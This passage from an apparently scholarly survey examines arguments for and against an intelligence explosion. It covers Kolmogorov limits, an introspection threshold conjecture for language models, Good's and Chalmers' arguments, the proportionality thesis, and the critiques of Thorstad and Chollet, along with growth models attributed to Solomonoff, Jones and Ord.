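The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy appeals to limits of this kind in arguing against unlimited recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves its own ability to improve. Zhang and colleagues summarise his 2015 classification of self-improvement. Weak self-improvement makes a system perform better within a fixed method and has diminishing returns, while the strong kind is recursive and could in principle continue without bound. The Kolmogorov limit also applies to the strong kind. If greater intelligence required greater Kolmogorov complexity, a closed line that improved its own methods a million times would still gain almost no intelligence.

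But greater intelligence doesn't generally require greater complexity. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and a short program could use them to follow every possible continuation to the end of the game. It would need far longer than the age of the universe to choose its opening move, but no program, however complex, could play better.

A closed line can also gain practical skill by spending time on computation. Programmers have computed the correct result of every chess position with seven or fewer pieces. The tables of results fill many terabytes, but a short program can generate them from the rules, so their Kolmogorov complexity is small. A parent that knows only the rules may blunder in these endings. If it spends a year computing the tables and gives them to its child, the child will play every ending perfectly and without delay. Someone who holds that speed is not intelligence can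 reply that the parent would have found the same moves eventually. That may be right, but then the first agent in the line already had that intelligence, and the Kolmogorov limit did not prevent the child from having more.

The limit also allows descendants that don't resemble A₀. If A₀ has a complexity of one million bits, its descendants can be any of the roughly 2 to the power of one million programs of up to about that complexity. The best of these programs might be vastly more intelligent than A₀. Whether the line ever reaches that program depends on how well its members can search and test, which Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure.

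The limit does restrict knowledge of particular facts. In a telephone directory with 50,000 entries, each with a seven-digit number that nobody could guess from the name, the numbers alone contain about 1.2 million bits. If a closed line starts with much less than that, no descendant will know the directory, however long it thinks. A descendant could print every possible directory, but it couldn't tell which was correct. The same is true of the map of an unfamiliar city or the genome of a new virus.

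Yampolskiy's pessimism is also justified for one kind of mathematics. Gregory Chaitin proved that a sound formal theory whose axioms fit into k bits can't prove, of any particular string of digits, that its Kolmogorov complexity is greater than k plus a constant, although infinitely many statements of this form are true. A closed line of agents that prove only truths can therefore prove hardly more of these statements after a million generations than its first member could. This doesn't imply that such a line would make equally little progress in chess, engineering or most of mathematics, where the difficulty is working out what follows from things already known.

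Outside information raises the limit in proportion to its amount. A megabyte of new text can add up to eight million bits. If a breeder outside the line picks one of 20 children in every generation, each choice adds up to 4.3 bits, for a total of up to about 4.3 million bits over a million generations. But if the parent chooses by a fixed test already in its code, its choices add nothing beyond the original allowance. Each coin toss also adds a bit, but random digits don't help until a test picks out the useful ones.

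### Introspection as a threshold for language models

Zhang and colleagues apply von Neumann's idea to large language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT. Most attempts to have these models improve themselves soon stall, and they suggest this is because the models fall below a similar threshold. Since no one has a suitable measure of a model's complexity, they define this threshold by what a system can do. To cross it, a system must be capable of what they call introspection, which means simulating its own operations and using the results to decide what to change.

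Their mathematics starts from a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. Let f be any procedure that takes a program and always finishes by outputting a program. Kleene proved that some program e behaves exactly like f(e), the program that f makes out of it. If f turns any program into one that simulates it for a fixed number of steps, the theorem yields a program that simulates itself. The number of steps is fixed because a simulation of a program that never stops would never finish either.

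Zhang and colleagues add a component that scores the simulation and another that modifies the code in response. The resulting program simulates itself, evaluates what happens and outputs a changed version, which can do the same. The simulator corresponds to von Neumann's constructor, and the code-modifying component corresponds to his extra device.

They prove that a finite series of modifications can turn a program of this kind into any program whatever. Conversely, a finite, self-contained program that can deliberately modify every part of itself must contain a description of its whole body and an interpreter that can read it. They also prove that no general method can decide whether a modification is an improvement, and show that, under a suitable notion of equivalence, their design matches the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change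 is beneficial.

These results are about which changes are possible. A program that can turn itself into any other program can also turn itself into a worse one, or one that does nothing. The theorem about self-description applies only to programs that can deliberately alter *everything* about themselves. Samuel's checkers program, however, improved without any description of its own code.

Zhang and colleagues go further and conjecture that, in their formal model, a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with the introspective design. They call this the Introspection Threshold Conjecture, and add that the design would not guarantee continually improving performance. In a much stronger, informal version of the conjecture, errors accumulate and progress stalls or reverses below a critical level of self-modelling, while every round brings genuine gains at or above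 that level. They don't prove this version, and their caveat about performance counts against the claim that every round brings gains.

The analogy with von Neumann's machine is also weaker than it looks. The machine needs a description of itself, but it copies that description without interpreting it and never has to predict its own behaviour. Evolution produced more capable organisms for billions of years before any of them could model themselves. A parent that builds a child of a different design may need to understand the child far better than it understands itself, much as an engineer can design a computer chip without knowing how neurons work. Introspection would surely help an agent repair its own faults, but it is much less clear why every line of improving agents should need it.

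To judge how close current models are to the threshold, Zhang and colleagues look for four abilities: modelling oneself, predicting one's own behaviour, detecting one's own errors and using the results to improve. The evidence they review is mixed. Binder and colleagues found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour could, which suggests that it has some private access to its own workings. Song and colleagues compared 21 models and found no such advantage on questions about grammar. They concluded that a model's reports match its own behaviour about as well as they match that of any similar model. Zhang and colleagues call the overall result quasi-introspection, meaning incomplete and unreliable self-knowledge. Much of the evidence comes from models that newer ones have surpassed.

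They also point out that a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, are far too large for the model to take in at once as text, and that nobody has shown that a deployed model can read and control its own weights. These obstacles to complete introspection need not prevent improvement, since a program can work through a large file piece by piece, and ordinary training improves the weights without anyone understanding them.

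Zhang and colleagues say that their survey is not meant to test the formal theory. A test would need a way to determine whether a system is above the threshold before anyone sees how far it improves. Otherwise, researchers could explain any failure by saying that the system was below it. They could then build systems that differ only in how much access they have to their own code and weights, give them all the same data, computing time and external tests, and let them modify themselves for many rounds. If gains continued only in systems with nearly complete self-access, and stopped when the researchers removed that access, the conjecture would have strong support. If gains rose smoothly with access, introspection would help, but there would be no threshold. If a system with no usable description of itself kept producing better successors for as long as the others did, introspection would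 not be necessary.

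## The view that each generation can build a better one

In von Neumann's design, a child improves on its parent only when a copying error happens to help. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected machines to design better successors deliberately. He wrote that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could use it to design an even better one, and an "explosion" would clearly follow.

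His better-known version, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), takes up a single paragraph:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that it would leave human intelligence far behind.

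The argument starts with a human-built machine that far surpasses people, so it assumes that a creation can be more intelligent than its creator. Anyone who rejects this assumption will deny that people could build the first ultraintelligent machine. The argument is meant to show those who accept it that each later generation will also surpass its creator.

### From a better machine to an explosion

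By definition, an ultraintelligent machine is a better designer than any person. Chalmers supplies the step needed to conclude that such a machine, M, can design a machine better than itself. People designed M, so the best machine people can design is at least as good as M. M is a better designer than people, so it can design a machine better than their best, and therefore better than M.

This step works only if "people" means the same thing throughout. The definition compares M with any one person, but thousands of people may have worked together to build M. M could surpass each of them and still be unable to match what they achieved as a group. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) set separate milestones for a machine that solves problems about as well as a person and, later, a machine with the capacity of the whole computer science community.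 He allowed about ten years between them, which he thought was long enough to build ten thousand copies of the human-level machine. If copies can work together as people do, machines could still build a better one, but later than the argument suggests.

The reasoning then repeats with M's child, which is more intelligent than M. If greater intelligence always makes a better designer, the child can design something better than the best M could design, and therefore better than itself. The same holds for the grandchild and every later generation, which gives the every-step claim.

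But an intelligence explosion doesn't follow from this view. The line described earlier, which scores 100, 110, 115 and so on, never reaches 120, even if each parent creates the best child it can. Good's "even better machines" might also improve by smaller and smaller amounts, and his paragraph gives no reason to expect otherwise.

In his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers recounts how a teacher in the audience at a talk in Berkeley exposed the same gap with a parody. A superteacher is someone we have taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubts that we can train a superteacher. He also doubts that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who are 10% better at teaching, since the limits of the pupils' brains may cause diminishing returns.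 One relevant difference may be that a machine designer can build a bigger brain, while a teacher has to work with an existing one. Because the two arguments have the same form, anyone who accepts the original and rejects the parody needs a difference of this kind.

### Three premises

Chalmers rebuilt the argument in 2010 so that opponents would have to say which part they reject. He uses "AI" for an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. His premises are:

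1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also assumes that no defeater, such as a war, gets in the way.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it much faster, because they can plan ahead. By 2012 Chalmers relied mainly on the emulation argument. One of his reasons was Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's point that the evolution of intelligence might have been an extraordinary fluke, and that anyone who wonders about it necessarily lives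 where the fluke happened.

The second premise depends on an extendible method, meaning a method of creating intelligence that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible. Chalmers points out that having better sex doesn't give us more intelligent babies, though genetic engineering might change that. Brain emulation has a similar problem. Beyond a certain point, a more accurate emulation of someone's brain is more like that person but no more intelligent.

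He thinks other methods are probably extendible. If programmers write an AI directly, they will probably be able to improve it in several respects, as they can with almost any program. If the AI comes from machine learning or artificial evolution, they can improve the algorithm or run it for longer. He doubts that direct programming will be the method that succeeds, so learning and evolution are the more important cases.

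This is reasonable but not conclusive, because a program can get faster or more reliable without getting more intelligent. The first two premises are also in some tension. Emulation is the route to AI that Chalmers relies on most, but he admits that it isn't extendible. He answers that emulated brains would help people find an extendible method, for instance by running on faster hardware or by letting researchers experiment on them.

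The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replies that a small extension is enough, since the method only has to take us from AI to AI+. After that he expects the machines themselves to find new methods.

### The proportionality thesis

The third premise carries the line from AI+ to superintelligence, and it depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. In the notation used earlier, G(x) is the intelligence of agent x, and G′(x) is the highest intelligence that x can give to a child. The thesis holds that if a is more intelligent than b, then

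G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

Suppose people score 100 and create a machine that scores 110. The best machine they can create therefore scores at least 110. The new machine is 1.1 times as intelligent as they are, so by the thesis the best machine it can create scores at least 1.1 times 110, or 121. That machine can create one that scores at least 133.1, and so on. After 49 generations of 10% gains, intelligence is more than a hundred times its original level.

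The line that levels off below 120 violates the proportionality thesis. Its second member is 1.1 times as intelligent as its first, but the best child the second can create scores 115, only about 1.05 times the score of the first's best child, 110. The thesis is therefore strong enough to close the gap in the 1965 argument, whereas the weaker claim that more intelligent agents are better designers is not.

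Chalmers doesn't need the thesis to be true of every possible agent, only of one type of system that people can build. Still, he calls it the most crucial assumption in the argument. Two years later Chalmers called it the key issue, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had focused on it. (The philosopher David Thorstad has since attacked it in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.)

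The support for this thesis is thin given how much depends on it. Chalmers suggests that a 10% gain in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain bigger than 10%. His example is Alan Turing, whose lead over ordinary people in design ability he takes to be fairly small, even though Turing's work led to the computer. The example shows that a modest advantage can determine whether someone makes an invention at all. But the computer could only be invented once, so we can't infer from it how much a designer 10% better than Turing would have added. Chalmers also needs a scale on which Turing's lead was small, because it was enormous if we judge people by what they can design.

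Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, examines the question in more detail. He thinks the answer depends on the returns on reinvesting intelligence in making more intelligence, and he introduces this idea with the analogy of a nuclear reactor. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases further neutrons, which may split more atoms. Let k be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if k is above 1, it grows. Similarly, each gain in an AI's intelligence may enable a further gain that is smaller or larger than the last. In the line that levels off, each gain is half the previous one, so k is 0.5. If each gain leads to another at least as large, k is 1 or more.

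The first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, also shows that k alone doesn't determine how fast a reaction grows, though Yudkowsky doesn't claim that AI will behave like uranium. Its k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled only every two minutes because the reaction depended on a small fraction of neutrons that emerge late. With the same k and no need for the late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that could improve itself by rewriting its software, without waiting for new chip factories, would be more like the faster reaction.

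Yudkowsky's case for a high k starts with human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving brains doesn't seem to have become steeply harder. He calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified, but says a more careful one reaches roughly the same conclusion. He adds that people benefited from agriculture, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the algorithms their brains use. An AI could use its gains to improve itself in all three ways.

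I find this more persuasive than the Turing example, because natural selection didn't become a better designer as our ancestors became more intelligent.

Evolution steadily produced more intelligent brains without itself improving, which suggests that a process that does improve could do better. But the evidence stops at human intelligence, and later steps may be harder. The point about flukes also applies here. Steady gains may be rare, since we could not have evolved to observe a planet where brains stopped improving early.

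A moderate position puts k only slightly above 1. Yudkowsky attributes it to the economist Robin Hanson, though Hanson hadn't confirmed the description. The world economy already consists of intelligent agents who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. On this view, no single AI would contribute more than a tiny share of progress, and growth would speed up gradually as AIs took over more of the work. The economy could still end up doubling in somewhere between a month and a year.

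### What could stop the line

Chalmers concedes that he has no knockdown argument against three sorts of obstacle.

Structural obstacles would mean that gains in any relevant ability don't lead to large enough further gains. People might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, though Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to come close to it. People might also be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves even though such things are possible, but he thinks the arguments for AI and AI+ give some reason to believe they can. Gains might also shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, which he considers perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. Alexander's theorem would be another if real agents met its conditions, since it would rule out even the first increase in intelligence, as Alexander measures it.

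A line of agents could also get stuck at a design that no small change improves, like a climber who only walks uphill and ends up on top of a foothill. Chalmers replies that a design can change in an enormous number of directions, so a dead end in all of them is less likely. Designers can also jump to a promising design some distance away without going through the designs in between.

Correlation obstacles arise if the ability that grows isn't one that people care about. Programming skill might improve greatly while skill in science or diplomacy doesn't. Chalmers thinks a weaker connection between abilities would be enough, because a superb programmer who is a poor scientist may still be able to write a program that is a good scientist. He considers it an open question how closely such abilities go together in machines.

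Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, which can be situational, such as a disaster or a shortage of energy, or motivational. People might decide not to build AI+, or AI+ systems might conclude that creating successors is against their interests. When Chalmers discussed the subject at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government wouldn't try to prevent AI+, because another country might then build it first. Chalmers considers manifestation obstacles the most serious kind.

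Chalmers admits that the boundary between the groups is blurry. If an agent knows how to design a better child but can't get enough computers to build it, one could say either that the agent lacks the ability or that circumstances keep the agent from using it. The choice matters because counting more kinds of shortage as defeaters weakens the claim that superintelligence will arrive if there are no defeaters.

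### Faster is not the same as more intelligent

Suppose that a generation of machines takes one year to design a generation that runs twice as fast. The new machines do the same amount of work in six months, the next ones in three months, and so on. In years, the total is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 2.

All the generations after the first therefore fit into one further year. The twentieth takes about a minute.

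The calculation assumes that each new design takes the same amount of work. If each takes twice as much work as the last, the extra speed only offsets the extra work, and every generation takes a year. The calculation also assumes that everything involved in the work speeds up. Suppose that one month of the first year is spent waiting for a factory that never gets any faster. The next generation then takes 6.5 months and the one after that 3.75, so only two generations fit into the second year instead of infinitely many. The calculation also needs speed to keep doubling forever, which Chalmers and Hutter both expect the laws of physics to prevent.

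Solomonoff used a more detailed model. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting machines, with the human community as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, starting at 1, and let R be the rate of spending on machines. Then

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

The community grows faster when computing is cheaper, and computing gets cheaper faster when the community is larger. Solomonoff chose A so that a community of constant size would double x every four years. Together the equations give

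dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Because the growth rate rises with the square of c, the community becomes infinite in a finite time. This takes 4.62 years if R is 1, 11.11 years if R is 0.1 and 21.51 years if R is 0.01.

Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity, writing that such results usually show that the equations no longer apply, but he thought a hundredfold increase within those 11 years was very likely. He thought the critical assumption was that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. Past declines had required a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted that expecting more of them was partly a matter of faith.

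Neither calculation shows that later agents are more intelligent. In the series of doublings, every generation could have the same mind and run it faster. In Solomonoff's model, c measures research capacity, so a value of 100 could mean a hundred times as many researchers of the same ability. Solomonoff did add, as an afterthought, that a machine with n times the capacity should get much more than n times as much research done, because its parts can share information far better than two people can by talking. But that is a further claim about intelligence that the equations don't include.

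Speed matters more when intelligence also increases. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last and twice as fast, the 49 generations needed for a hundredfold rise in intelligence fit into two years. But the only support for the 10% gain is still the proportionality thesis.

Hutter separates speed from intelligence by imagining a society of simulated people whose computers keep getting faster. If the simulation speeds up their surroundings at the same rate as their minds, they notice nothing. To any of them who can see the outside world, it appears to slow down, and the people there seem slower but no less intelligent.

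Observers outside the simulation have the opposite experience. At first they can record events inside it and replay them in slow motion, though they fall further and further behind. Eventually their equipment can't keep up. What they do record may look like random noise, because an efficient society compresses its data, and perfectly compressed data is indistinguishable from noise. Hutter concludes that neither group would necessarily ever observe an intelligence explosion, and he asks in what sense one would have happened.

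If only one agent speeds up and its surroundings don't, it has more time to think about each thing it observes, so it should make better decisions. Many search programs, for example, find better answers when they have more time. But the agent also gets less new information for each hour of its own thinking, and Hutter suspects there may be a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information.

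Chalmers thinks an explosion would be easier to notice than Hutter suggests. Some processes would probably not speed up, so the inhabitants could compare themselves with those, and better algorithms would make a difference in kind that they could recognise. He proposes distinguishing improvements in speed from improvements in algorithms and stipulating which count as greater intelligence.

One way to apply this distinction is to give parent and child the same problems and the same number of computing steps. A child that merely runs faster will then do no better than its parent, while one with a better algorithm may solve problems that its parent can't. The proportionality thesis requires gains of this second kind.

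## The view that gains continue but shrink

Suppose an agent creates a child 10% more intelligent than itself, that child creates one 5% more intelligent than itself, and each later percentage gain is half the one before. If the first agent scores 100, its descendants score 110, 115.5, 118.4, 119.9 and so on. Every generation surpasses its parent, but none scores above about 121.4, and most of the rise comes in the first three generations.

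Skeptics who expect intelligence to keep growing by smaller and smaller gains must also assume that the gains shrink quickly. Suppose the first gain is 10% and each later percentage gain is 90% as large as the one before. Intelligence then levels off at about 2.7 times its starting level. If each gain is 98% as large as the one before, it levels off at about 130 times the starting level, and at 99%, about 17,000 times.

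### Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He doubts that their intelligence will then grow exponentially or faster until it is thousands of times ours. He considers such growth so implausible at the outset that only strong evidence should make anyone confident of it.

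Thorstad points out that fast growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. He cites a United Nations projection that it will instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100. But Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer's finding that population and economic growth rates have risen substantially over the past million years.

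Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and those that remain are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Rich countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years or so, a trend called Moore's law, but the productivity of their research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad admits that machines could keep track of a growing body of knowledge better than people can. But he thinks research gets harder mainly because the remaining problems are harder, which would still be true if machines did the research.

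The chip figures also allow a more hopeful reading. The doublings continued because research effort grew about as fast as its productivity fell, roughly 7% a year, and machines might increase the effort much faster than that. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) says that worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues that progress can speed up in calendar time even when each improvement takes more work than the last, if enough contributors work in parallel and share their results. However, much of the recent growth in AI labour comes from companies buying more chips. If that spending levelled off, AI systems would have to supply the extra research effort by improving themselves, which is much harder.

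Bottlenecks are another reason for doubt. If a program spends a tenth of its time on a step nobody can speed up, it can never run more than ten times faster, however much the other steps improve. Thorstad expects self-improving AI to meet many such steps, including mining materials, building factories and generating power. Even so, the limit may be high enough to matter a lot. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster, every year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

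Physical limits have already slowed improvements in chips. The smallest transistors are only about ten times the width of an atom, and circuits overheat if engineers push too much energy through them. New chip plants cost billions of dollars. Thorstad infers that any path to better AI will eventually meet similar limits. The evidence is strongest for hardware, since a better algorithm can run on the same chip.

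Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites Thompson and colleagues' survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts that anyone would call today's computers 33 million times more intelligent.

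This argument depends heavily on the choice of scale. Chess ratings use the Elo system, which Ord points out is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points a decade therefore improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in its odds of winning. Thorstad invites his opponents to propose a measure that grows exponentially, and the odds of winning are such a measure. But he also asks them to explain why a rise in their measure should bring a proportional rise in the ability to design intelligent machines, and the growth in chess odds doesn't provide that explanation.

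### His objections to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, whose modest advantage in ability over other people led to the computer. Thorstad objects that this example covers only one period in a field's development, and the one most favourable to the thesis. Easy discoveries are still available when a field is new, so a skeptic can agree that gains were large in Turing's day and still expect them to shrink.

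The example also switches between intelligence and design ability. The thesis is that more intelligent agents are proportionately better at design, but Turing's lead over his contemporaries was in design. Many of them may have been more intelligent and still unable to do what he did. Replacing intelligence with design ability in the thesis doesn't help either, because Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything.

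Nick Bostrom offers a more detailed argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He divides the effort that goes into improving a system, which he calls optimization power, by the system's resistance to improvement, which he calls recalcitrance:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance.

If a system contributes effort to its own improvement in proportion to its intelligence, I, and recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving it) stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom also considers a case in which recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so improvement gets easier as the system gets smarter. In that case, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

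To support his assumption that recalcitrance falls, Bostrom supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he says roughly matches Moore's law combined with better software. Thorstad replies that the effort wasn't constant, since chip research effort had to grow 18-fold, and that doubling a chip's capacity doesn't double its intelligence. With both corrections, the history suggests that recalcitrance rises.

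Bostrom also describes ways in which recalcitrance might be low. Engineers could quickly simplify the first working emulation of a brain, give an AI the whole Library of Congress to read, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible but sees no reason to think they would take a system to superintelligence. Humanity, for example, already has the Library of Congress. Bostrom's other suggestions are that a single software insight might be enough, or that AI might improve rapidly once it relied mostly on general reasoning. Thorstad says these only restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

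Thorstad's criticisms weaken the arguments for an explosion more than they establish how fast gains will shrink. His figures on drugs, crops and chips show research getting harder in fields where people did the research and the products did not contribute to it.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky

The AI researcher François Chollet reached a similar conclusion by another route in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that a brain is intelligent only together with a body, an environment and a culture, so improving the brain alone soon stops helping. He added that self-improving systems become harder to improve as their other parts become bottlenecks and opposing forces arise. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded.

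Part of their disagreement is about words. Chollet denies that general intelligence exists, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method beats random guessing when one averages over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that this average is dominated by worlds without patterns, where a thousand heads in a row would reveal nothing about the next toss. Our world has patterns, and some methods find more of them than others. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance suits only one kind of coin. Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a chance of

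(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

after M heads and N tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is about two-thirds. Laplace's rule can learn the bias of any coin, and a person is more general still. If the tosses keep repeating the pattern heads, tails, tails, a person soon predicts each one, while Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads.

Both can accept the theorem. Nothing is general in the sense of being good at every conceivable problem, but the sense that matters for an intelligence explosion is being good at a wide range of the problems our world presents. In that sense, people are more general than octopuses, and a machine might be more general than people.

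The word "self-improving" causes similar trouble, because applying it to AI systems doesn't settle how fast they would improve. Chollet says the world is full of self-improving systems, such as robots that make better robots, empires that use their armies to expand and investments that earn money to invest. Yudkowsky agrees that these are feedback loops but notes that some loops, such as the neutron chain reaction in a nuclear weapon, run much faster than others.

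Other exchanges are about facts. Chollet points out that children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence, and he doubts that a human brain could learn to control an octopus's body. Yudkowsky answers that needing some experience doesn't mean needing a lot. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, took three days to surpass everything people had learned about the game over centuries. But Go is a favourable case, because the rules show who won and a practice game takes very little time. A machine that had to learn from physical experiments could not practise so quickly.

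Chollet also argues that people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world, so a superhuman AI wouldn't either. Yudkowsky replies that no human has a brain a hundred times larger than anyone else's. By the same reasoning, no human could reach the moon, because the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets. This is a fair objection to Chollet's inference, though it doesn't show how much power greater intelligence would bring.

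Chollet argues that civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI, and that a single AI, like a single person, will not be able to create something better than itself. Yudkowsky answers that people combine their efforts badly. The chess champion Garry Kasparov won an online game against thousands of players who coordinated their moves under the guidance of four chess masters. One AI with faster communication between its parts might likewise do more than a large group of people. However, a chess game is weak evidence about research, because a group can divide research work among its members.

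The most relevant factual dispute is about the history of scientific progress. Chollet says that progress has been linear, and that physics advanced no further between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent history but blames human institutions. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who liked parts of Chollet's essay, holds that science has been accelerating because scientists use each discovery to make more. There is no agreed unit of scientific progress, so the answer also depends partly on how progress is measured.

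Chollet also makes the broader claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially in practice. Yudkowsky points to the world economy, which has grown exponentially for a long time. This example refutes the general claim, but it doesn't show that AI could grow exponentially without outside help, since economic growth has also drawn on a growing population.

Finally, Chollet says that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagines researchers who think 1,000 times faster but can't run new physics or biology experiments, and guesses that AI research might go 50 times faster. He thinks giving today's researchers computers 1,000 times faster would speed up their work at most fivefold. Both numbers are guesses about something economists have since tried to measure.

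### Returns and the shape of growth

A common growth model makes these disagreements more precise. Let A be the level of some ability, and suppose that its rate of improvement depends on a power of its current level:

dA/dt = cAʳ,

where c is a positive constant. The exponent r determines how much a higher level helps with further improvement. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of improvement. If r is 2, doubling A quadruples it.

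In each row below, A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 10% a year.

| r | Type of growth | A after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | slower than linear | 1.41 | 1.73 | 2.24 |
| 0 | linear | 1.50 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | between linear and exponential | 1.56 | 2.25 | 4.00 |
| 1 | exponential | 1.65 | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| 1.5 | faster than exponential | 1.78 | 4.00 | infinite |
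| 2 | faster than exponential | 2.00 | infinite | none |

Whenever r is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls over time, but none of these curves levels off. Even when r is −1, A eventually passes every level. If a line stalls at 1.21 times its starting ability, the cause must be something the equation leaves out, such as a drag that grows faster than ability and eventually cancels the gains.

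The rows also look much alike at first. After five years the highest value is less than one and a half times the lowest, although one curve is halfway to the time when it becomes infinite and another will take decades to triple. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can provide evidence for or against an explosion but can't settle the matter.

Economists explain the exponent with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995:

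dA/dt = δLᵝ¹A¹⁻ᵝ²,

where L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent β₁ (written here as ᵝ¹) is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β₂ (written as ᵝ²) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers is constant, r equals 1 − β₂, and growth is slower than exponential.

Now suppose that AI systems do the research on a fixed supply of chips, and that A measures how efficiently they run. Doubling A then doubles the number of AI researchers, so L grows along with A and r becomes 1 + β₁ − β₂. If β₁ is 0.7 and β₂ is 0.5, r rises from 0.5 with human researchers to 1.2 with AI researchers. Ideas still get harder to find, as Thorstad says, but the number of researchers grows fast enough to outweigh this. If β₁ is only 0.4, r is 0.9 and growth gradually slows. The outcome therefore depends on which of the two effects is larger.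 Ord adds that the model describes an explosion in labour, because it adds more researchers without making them more intelligent.

### Generation time

When r is above 1, the curve has a vertical asymptote, a date at which A becomes infinite. Ord argues that real AI systems are much less likely to reach such a point than the equation suggests. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI has to finish building a successor before that successor can help build the next.

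Suppose each generation's ability equals the previous generation's ability plus the square of that ability. In continuous time this is the case r = 2, in which ability becomes infinite in finite time. In separate steps, the generations score 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. This is far faster than exponential growth, yet every generation has a finite score. An asymptote would require generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite.

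Ord expects every kind of improvement to take some minimum time. Developing a new way to make chips can take decades, and developing a better way to train a model can take months. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools, in seconds, but this improves only a small part of the system and soon stops helping. Once the time between generations reaches its minimum, a fixed percentage gain per generation produces ordinary exponential growth, though the growth may be very fast. Ord therefore thinks an explosion would plausibly start at the pace of human research, accelerate as AI took over, settle into a faster exponential and finally level off.

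In this analysis, the normal case is growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote. For example, a measure that grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on reaches about 310 times its starting level within a year, but it never becomes infinite.

### Estimates of the feedback's strength

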